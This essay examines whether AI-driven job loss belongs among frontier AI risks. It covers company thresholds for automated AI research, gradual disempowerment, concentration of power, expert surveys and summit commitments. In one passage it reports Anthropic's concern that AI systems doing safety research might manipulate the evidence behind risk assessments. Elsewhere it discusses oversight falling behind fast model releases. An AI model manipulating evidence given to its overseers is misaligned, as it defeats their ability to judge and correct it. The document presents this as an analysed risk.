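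Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and left this threshold out, though it acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

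*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 speed for seven months before OpenAI stopped, the company would have made about three years' progress. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. A superhuman research agent would trigger the threshold without any waiting period, which weakens the objection about timing, but OpenAI itself would have to judge whether its model was such an agent.

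The post proposes that companies halt when a model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR. An outside body could check this, which is an improvement, but the check would be expensive. Two months is about 350 working hours, so having people attempt 20 such tasks for comparison would mean paying for about 7,000 hours of work. A model might also meet this threshold by writing long programs while still being poor at choosing which experiments to run.

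### Faster progress and weaker oversight

OpenAI is concerned that, at the Critical level, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company can find and reduce them. Suppose a safety team needs eight weeks to test each generation of models. The team can finish each round of tests before the next generation arrives if generations are 20 weeks apart. But if a new one arrives every four weeks, after 40 weeks the company will have built ten generations and the team will have tested only five.

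The company could use AI to speed up the testing, but Anthropic warns that AI systems might then do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic therefore wants very high standards of proof at this stage. Oversight also costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, an expense that a company in a close race may be tempted to avoid.

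Stealing a model is also more dangerous if the model can automate AI research. Google points out that someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other thresholds in its framework. Even if the stolen model weren't good at biology or hacking, it could help to build one that was.

The thresholds don't cover researchers' livelihoods, but replacing researchers removes a safeguard. An employee who notices that something is wrong can refuse to continue or report it to the state. A company that automates its research has fewer people who can do this. Workers in many other jobs also restrain the organisations that depend on them, and much of the wider argument about automation is based on this.

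Anthropic's threshold covers AI research and any other field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because automating it could quickly lead to similar progress in the other fields. Accounting and translation are not among the examples, and automating either alone would hardly change who holds power.

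### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without a rebellion by AI systems or a sudden jump in capabilities. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
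3. If AI does the work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence decisions, and might struggle even to feed themselves.

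The second step is the most important. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. If wages stopped, companies would have less reason to make what those people need.

Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this dependence encouraged states to educate their populations and extend political rights. They also point to rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Because such a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes, it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies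 might behave the same way.

Oil wealth doesn't inevitably undermine democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But it still taxes its workers and relies on them to run its hospitals, police and armed forces, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed hardly anyone's labour.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because all the ways of reversing it might fail together. People without jobs can't strike, people without money have little influence as consumers, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might stop a revolt before it began. Even brutal governments of the past needed people to carry out their orders, which put some limit on what they could do.

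Labour automation could disempower people without making them destitute. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is rich by standard measures. Most people would probably accept relative disempowerment for a long time, which might make absolute disempowerment harder to prevent.

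*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from displaced workers to people who can't afford to live, and classifies it as gradual loss of control. In OpenAI's governance framework, by contrast, loss of control means that people can't control a model. A society could be gradually disempowered even if every model obeyed its owner and passed every safety test, because the owners would no longer need anyone else.

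### Concentration of power

A small group of people who control the AI, rather than the AI systems themselves, could gain the power that other people lose. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the experts placed this centralization of power among the five most severe AI risks.

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has so far needed many people's help. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons might have carried out the attack. This danger could arise without mass unemployment, because a government could automate its army and police while nine tenths of the population still had jobs. It would no longer have to worry about soldiers disobeying, though a general strike could still threaten it.

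Similar reasoning applies inside an AI company. If a few executives could use AI to do the work of thousands of employees, they would need far fewer people's consent to misuse the technology. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research in key fields, developers restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with their models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally.

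In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition can stop one company from dominating the others, but it doesn't restore workers' bargaining power. An employer that can choose between five suppliers of cheap AI labour needs its staff even less than one that has to buy from a single supplier.

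### Partial and near-total automation

The argument about gradual disempowerment depends on how much work AI takes over. When AI does only some of it, the remaining workers may become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

An invented economy shows how this could happen. It makes one product, and each unit requires ten different tasks. It has 100 workers, who can each do any one task a day, and enough machines to do 300 tasks a day.

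| Tasks that machines can do | Units made per day | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Workers |
| 5 of the 10 | 20 | Workers |
| 7 of the 10 | 33 | Workers |
| 8 of the 10 | 40 | Machines |

When seven of the ten tasks are automated, some machines stand idle because there aren't enough people for the other three. Employers compete for workers, so wages are likely to be high. When eight are automated, the remaining two tasks occupy only 80 people. The other 20 have to do work that a machine could do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine would cost. Since those 20 could also replace any of the 80, everyone's wages fall to that level, even though two of the ten tasks still require people.

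The turning point depends on the number of machines. If there were enough to do 900 tasks a day, workers would still be scarce after eight tasks had been automated. Real workers can't switch freely between jobs, so a translator might lose out long before an electrician did. But the example shows why an early rise in wages wouldn't disprove Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Bargaining power can follow the same pattern. Suppose a port replaces 950 of its 1,000 dockers with automated cranes but needs the other 50 to maintain them. Those 50 can shut down the port, so each has more power than before. The 950 have lost theirs and will need new jobs or help from the government. But as long as most people can find other work that somebody needs, workers as a whole can still strike and still pay much of the government's taxes. If AI can also maintain the cranes and do nearly every other job the dockers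 might move to, workers can no longer put pressure on employers by striking, or on the government through the taxes they pay.

Partial displacement is mostly a problem of income and retraining, however painful it is. It becomes a problem of control if it replaces certain workers, such as soldiers and AI researchers, or if it continues until very few people do work that anyone needs. Payroll data so far show no widespread job losses, so the United States is still in the partial stage.

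### Votes, ownership and redistribution

People could still have political influence through the vote if automation took their jobs. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet governments in many democracies spend a great deal on them and are afraid to cut their pensions, which is good evidence that political influence doesn't have to come from a job. Their example is less reassuring about a society in which almost nobody works, because pensioners live among workers, and human officials and police carry out the laws they vote for.

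Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but matter less. Politicians might depend on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters might also get their news through AI. A parliament could respond by keeping its own human experts and insisting on laws that people can understand, but it would be competing with countries that governed faster by leaving more to AI.

People could also live on income from shares, but most own too little. At a return of 5% a year, replacing a $60,000 salary takes $1.2 million in shares, while a household with $20,000 in shares would receive $1,000. Even if everyone owned enough, the owners might leave all the decisions to AI systems that understood the businesses better. They would be rich but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

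Governments could replace lost income by taxing AI profits and making payments to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state instead of funding it. The state would gain economic leverage over them, and they would lose the influence that came from paying taxes.

That objection is serious for a benefit that a government can cut at any time, but weaker for payments that are hard to take away. If a country gave every citizen shares in AI companies while workers still had bargaining power, and courts protected their ownership, a later government would have to confiscate property to gain the same leverage. It might still do so if it no longer feared its citizens, but it would have to break the law openly. Ownership and redistribution are therefore much more useful if they are set up before workers lose their bargaining power.

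### Resistance

People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the problem while neglecting feedback that would slow it. People who feel threatened form unions, parties and protest movements. Two decades after the Luddites, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička notes that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and that writers have already bargained for rules on the use of AI.

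Public opinion about job losses can matter even when it is wrong about their cause. Jedlička points out that if a company dismisses staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, people direct their anger at AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but the historical examples are mixed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, fighting the movements that oppose it. Resistance could then lead to serious conflict instead of sensible regulation.

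Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI-powered police could predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they don't develop this point enough, and it does depend on governments acquiring such police before the public reacts. Who is right probably depends on timing. Workers who see the danger while employers and armies still need them can do a great deal about it, but a movement that formed after near-total automation would be far weaker.

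Jedlička thinks a uniform, global loss of human influence is unlikely, and expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems to absorb some of the shock. China's government could also control the technology more tightly, which might protect jobs but wouldn't necessarily protect citizens' influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to put countries at a disadvantage if they keep people in roles where AI performs better. A country could resist that pressure more easily if its rivals agreed to do the same.

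### AI as a normal technology

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread much as electricity did. They expected its economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. They also thought much human labour would shift to directing and supervising AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to happen slowly, so the claim about speed does not refute it. Thirty years would give governments more time, but they would still have to act. Some of the damage could also come early. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, giving employers even more reason to automate it.

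The claim about supervision is a much stronger challenge. If companies always need many people to direct AI and take responsibility for it, those people keep their bargaining power, and the third step of the argument never goes far enough to threaten human control. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push companies away from human supervision, because a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Which side is right could depend on the industry. The law may require a hospital to keep doctors in charge, while a trading firm whose staff need ten minutes to approve each deal will lose money to faster rivals.

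The automation of AI research will provide an early test of whether human supervision lasts, because AI companies have both the strongest models and the greatest incentive to use them for this work. If they still need large research staffs to choose experiments and check results after years of trying, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will gain support. The case for lasting human supervision will look much weaker if a company crosses Anthropic's threshold by becoming able to replace its whole research staff. Faster AI progress may then also leave less time to respond in other occupations.

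Testing individual models won't show how far a society has moved towards disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income, the share that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. A fall in workers' share from 60% to 55% could have many causes. A fall to 20%, with AI also making most large companies' investment decisions, would be strong evidence that people were losing economic influence. By then the loss might be difficult to reverse, so governments would need to decide in advance how large a fall should make them act.

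## The dispute over a narrow scope

A government could treat job losses as a frontier risk without believing that automation would end human control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the American state laws and the agenda for the Bletchley summit all leave out unemployment. Several reports on frontier AI include it, among them one that the British government published for the same summit. The two sides disagree about how severe the harm could be and whether a narrow list draws attention away from what it leaves out.

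### Official lists that include jobs

The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper divides the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It lists "labour market disruption" as a societal harm, along with bias and the spread of unreliable information. The paper names IT, finance and law as the most exposed sectors, and education, manufacturing, agriculture and mining as the least exposed. It also gives some grounds for optimism, noting that about 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940 and that AI had already begun to reduce paperwork in some roles.

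The government described job losses as a risk of frontier AI in a paper, and kept mass automation off the summit's agenda in another document. The two are compatible because the paper surveyed risks and did not set policy. But the paper weakens one official reason for treating job losses separately, which was that such risks come from AI both at the frontier and behind it. The paper left out narrow AI but still treated the effect of frontier models on the labour market as important enough to discuss.

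The International AI Safety Report 2026 is stronger evidence for including jobs, because it still covered the labour market after narrowing its scope to the frontier.

The World Internet Conference sorts frontier risks into five groups: misuse and crime, false information, failures of critical systems, "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", and catastrophic and existential risks. Employment is in the fourth group, along with education and people's capacity for independent judgement. The conference's report cites Bank of Korea research which found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs (94%) were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. South Korea also has fewer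 young people each year, which would lower total youth employment but wouldn't by itself explain why nearly all the losses were in exposed industries.

The conference counts effects on employment as a frontier risk but recommends handling them differently from a weapon. It judges each situation by its potential consequences and its urgency, which depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. For slow, widespread effects such as those on employment, it recommends tracking them across occupations and population groups, then adjusting training and support for people who change jobs. It reserves testing before release, with a delay if necessary, for widespread harms that are also fast and hard to reverse.

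| Document | Where it puts job losses | Response it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley agenda (2023) | Outside the summit's scope | Leave them to other bodies |
| UK government discussion paper (2023) | Societal harms | More research |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Systemic risks | None, because it doesn't recommend policies |
| World Internet Conference report (2026) | Social cognition and structural risks | Long-term monitoring, training and job support |

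None of these documents calls for developers to hold back a model because of its likely effect on jobs. The World Internet Conference comes closest, because it expects risks to move between its categories. If AI spread through offices so fast that retraining couldn't keep up, job losses would become urgent as well as widespread, and the case for assessing them before deployment would be much stronger. But the conference doesn't specify how many job losses would count as urgent. If annual losses in exposed occupations rose from 50,000 to 500,000, one government might call them urgent at 100,000 and another might never do so.

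### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate economic harm and dangerous capabilities on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw how the group had answered and could revise their ratings. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

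The study covered 24 risks from an existing classification. For each risk they knew about, experts estimated how likely five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They did this for one scenario in which companies and governments carried on as before, and another in which companies and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective measures against AI risks.

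In the first scenario, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and 18 of the 24 risks had a chance of at least 10%. In the second, five risks were still above 10%:

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, with mitigations |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
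| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

On these figures, a harm that OpenAI's framework leaves out is almost as likely to be catastrophic as the harms it tracks. The gap between them was wider in the first scenario. Mitigations lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities by about 10 points, one of the largest falls in the study. They lowered the figure for inequality and unemployment by less.

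The experts may have thought that benefits and retraining work less well than safeguards on a model. One participant argued that inequality is deeply rooted in the economy, and that AI could destroy jobs while enriching those who own it. If that is why the figure fell so little, there is reason to doubt that existing institutions will deal with the problem. But a low probability also has less room to fall than a high one, and Saeri and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few training courses and another a large new welfare programme.

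### A million deaths or $100 billion

The main weakness of the comparison is the definition of catastrophe. A harm was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating the two as equal puts a very low value on a life:

$100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = $100,000 per death

American regulators typically value each death that a safety rule prevents at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold.

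One participant objected that a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each being out of work for a year would count as catastrophic on the scale, even if society was flourishing. The $240 billion in wages lost with two million American jobs in the earlier example would be more than twice the threshold, even if nobody died. An engineered virus that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe", one level lower, if judged by deaths alone.

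The scale added to the confusion by describing a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", although that is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who went by the number would have given a much higher probability than one who went by the words. A loss of $50 billion did not fit any level, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap by raising the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm.

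The low financial threshold probably raised the figure for unemployment, but it may have done the same for cyberattacks, which can also cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than gradual social change, which would have lowered the figure for unemployment. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

The two figures also come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 participants, 66 claimed expertise in inequality and employment and 120 in dangerous capabilities. Each group may have been especially worried about its own subject. The difference between 11% and 12% is far too small to rank the two risks. In the first scenario, the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities ran from 16.9% to 26.4%.

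An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts answered 1% and a tenth answered 100%, the mean would be about 11%. The experts in this study disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level.

The "Inequality and unemployment" category also covered worse jobs and exploitative relationships between workers and employers, so the 11% is not an estimate of the chance of mass unemployment. Frontier risk was split across several categories, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Comparing unemployment with only one of these understates frontier risk, but adding them together would count some disasters twice.

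Another question in the study avoids most of these problems. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%. Dangerous capabilities, chosen by 22%, were also in the top five, but inequality and unemployment were not. This suggests that the experts as a whole were less worried about economic harm than we would infer from the 11%.

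All the probabilities may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But the frameworks they cite deal with dam safety, where a failure can kill people, and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide is much less alarming.

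The study shows that many people who work on AI risk take economic harm seriously, but not that the harm is as bad as an attack with a biological weapon or that the same rules would help. Saeri and colleagues themselves write that technical safeguards on a model cannot solve problems that come from the structure of markets and the distribution of wealth, which they leave to competition policy, labour protections and governance. One participant compared AI developers to makers of solar cells and argued that mine owners, unions and governments, rather than those makers, should be responsible for coal miners who lose their jobs.

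### The charge of distraction

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) sets out their complaints that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules, and that the agenda favoured speculative risks over threats "in the here and now". According to the British website Ekklesia, the signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the European and international trade union confederations.

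The complaint about exclusion was well founded. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that most of the civil society groups that came for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited.

It is harder to tell whether the narrow agenda also drew attention away from present harms. CSIS describes this as the greatest point of contention during and after the summit. Vice President Kamala Harris made the criticism diplomatically in a speech at the US embassy in London. She gave the example of an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

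The summit also discussed social harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three covered misuse, unexpected leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered crime, elections and global inequality, and its participants concluded that existing AI threatened democracy, civil rights and economic opportunity. But none of the eight summaries mentions jobs or unemployment.

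The summaries partly support the charge that the agenda was speculative. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially escape human control. But participants in the roundtable on misuse thought the latest models already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons.

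Job losses are hard to place in the argument over present and future harms. In 2023, employers were already using software to monitor some workers or decide whom to dismiss. But mass unemployment was as much a forecast as loss of control over AI. A government concerned only with proven harms would have had reason to regulate this software, but not yet to prepare for millions of lost jobs.

### Three survey experiments

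In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about existential risk makes people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences between the groups would come from the subject and not the writing.

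Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their ratings, compared with the control group. In the last three rows, a negative number would be evidence of distraction.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
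| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels use a stricter standard than the usual 5% level because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, about three or four would still look significant at the 5% level by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

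People who read the headlines about existential risk took it more seriously. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more worried. The only real sign of distraction is the result of −0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes an effect as large as −0.42.

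People in all groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi list job losses among the public's most pressing concerns. So if politicians neglected job losses after Bletchley, it was probably not because voters had stopped caring about them.

The experiments have clear limits. Participants read five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. By 2024 many of them must already have read warnings about human extinction, so a few more may have made little difference. The control group read nothing, so some of the changes may have come from reading anything about AI, rather than about existential risk. The published effects are for immediate harms in general, so they don't show whether concern about jobs in particular changed.

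A more basic problem is that the experiments also reveal very little about how governments divide their time. A person can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, because a high rating for one doesn't force a lower rating for the other. But the organisers of a summit with four sessions on risk and about 100 seats have to choose what to include.

### Agendas, laws and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also distinguishes the effects of existential warnings on individuals from their effects on institutions. The experiments count against the idea that these warnings distract individuals, but leave open how they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

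The evidence about institutions is mixed. On the day of the open letter, when concern about existential risk was at its height, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which dealt with job displacement as well as biological weapons. Ten American foundations announced more than $200 million on the first day of the summit for work focused mainly on AI's present harms. Both would have been unlikely if worry about catastrophe had displaced all other concerns.

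But the order's binding duties addressed frontier risk, not job losses. CSIS calls it a sprawling document that was specific about only a few issues, including biosecurity. Developers of the largest models had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. For workers, the order commissioned studies of the labour market and of support for displaced workers, along with voluntary principles for employers.

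Distraction is only one possible reason for this. Officials could require a handful of developers to report their test results, but no comparable duty would have prevented job losses. There were also hardly any job losses to respond to in 2023. Congress has so far passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate Democrats' bill for workers, so enacting frontier rules can't be what kept it from helping workers.

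The best evidence of a trade-off comes from the summits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how their focus broadened from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley, through Seoul and Paris, to AI's real-world impact at New Delhi in February 2026. Safety became a lower priority as the summits gave more attention to jobs and development. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, says that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi. The change had other causes too, including a host country with different priorities and an American government that, as Time reported, rejected global governance of AI outright. Still, the first and latest summits both suggest that such meetings have difficulty giving full attention to catastrophes and economic change at once.

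### The New Delhi commitments

In New Delhi, companies that develop frontier models made a promise about jobs. DGA Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The two commitments are voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), the first is to analyse how people use the companies' AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. The second is to improve testing for inclusion, which DGA Group describes as a matter of linguistic diversity.

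The first commitment is explicitly about employment, a real change from Bletchley. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the commitment's aim as producing evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation".

The New Delhi commitment is also much weaker than the one companies made about frontier risk at Seoul in 2024. In Seoul, they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The New Delhi commitment has no threshold for job losses. Time noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks, so they supplement the Seoul promises without connecting job losses to frontier risk.

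The published data could still help a labour ministry decide which occupations to watch. But aggregated figures would not identify employers, so economists could not match the data with payroll records. If the companies also counted tasks differently, even simple comparisons between their figures would be difficult.

The commitment is only to provide evidence. A developer that found its new model was rapidly replacing bookkeepers would keep its promise by publishing the figures. It could go on selling the model without slowing its release or helping anyone who had lost work.
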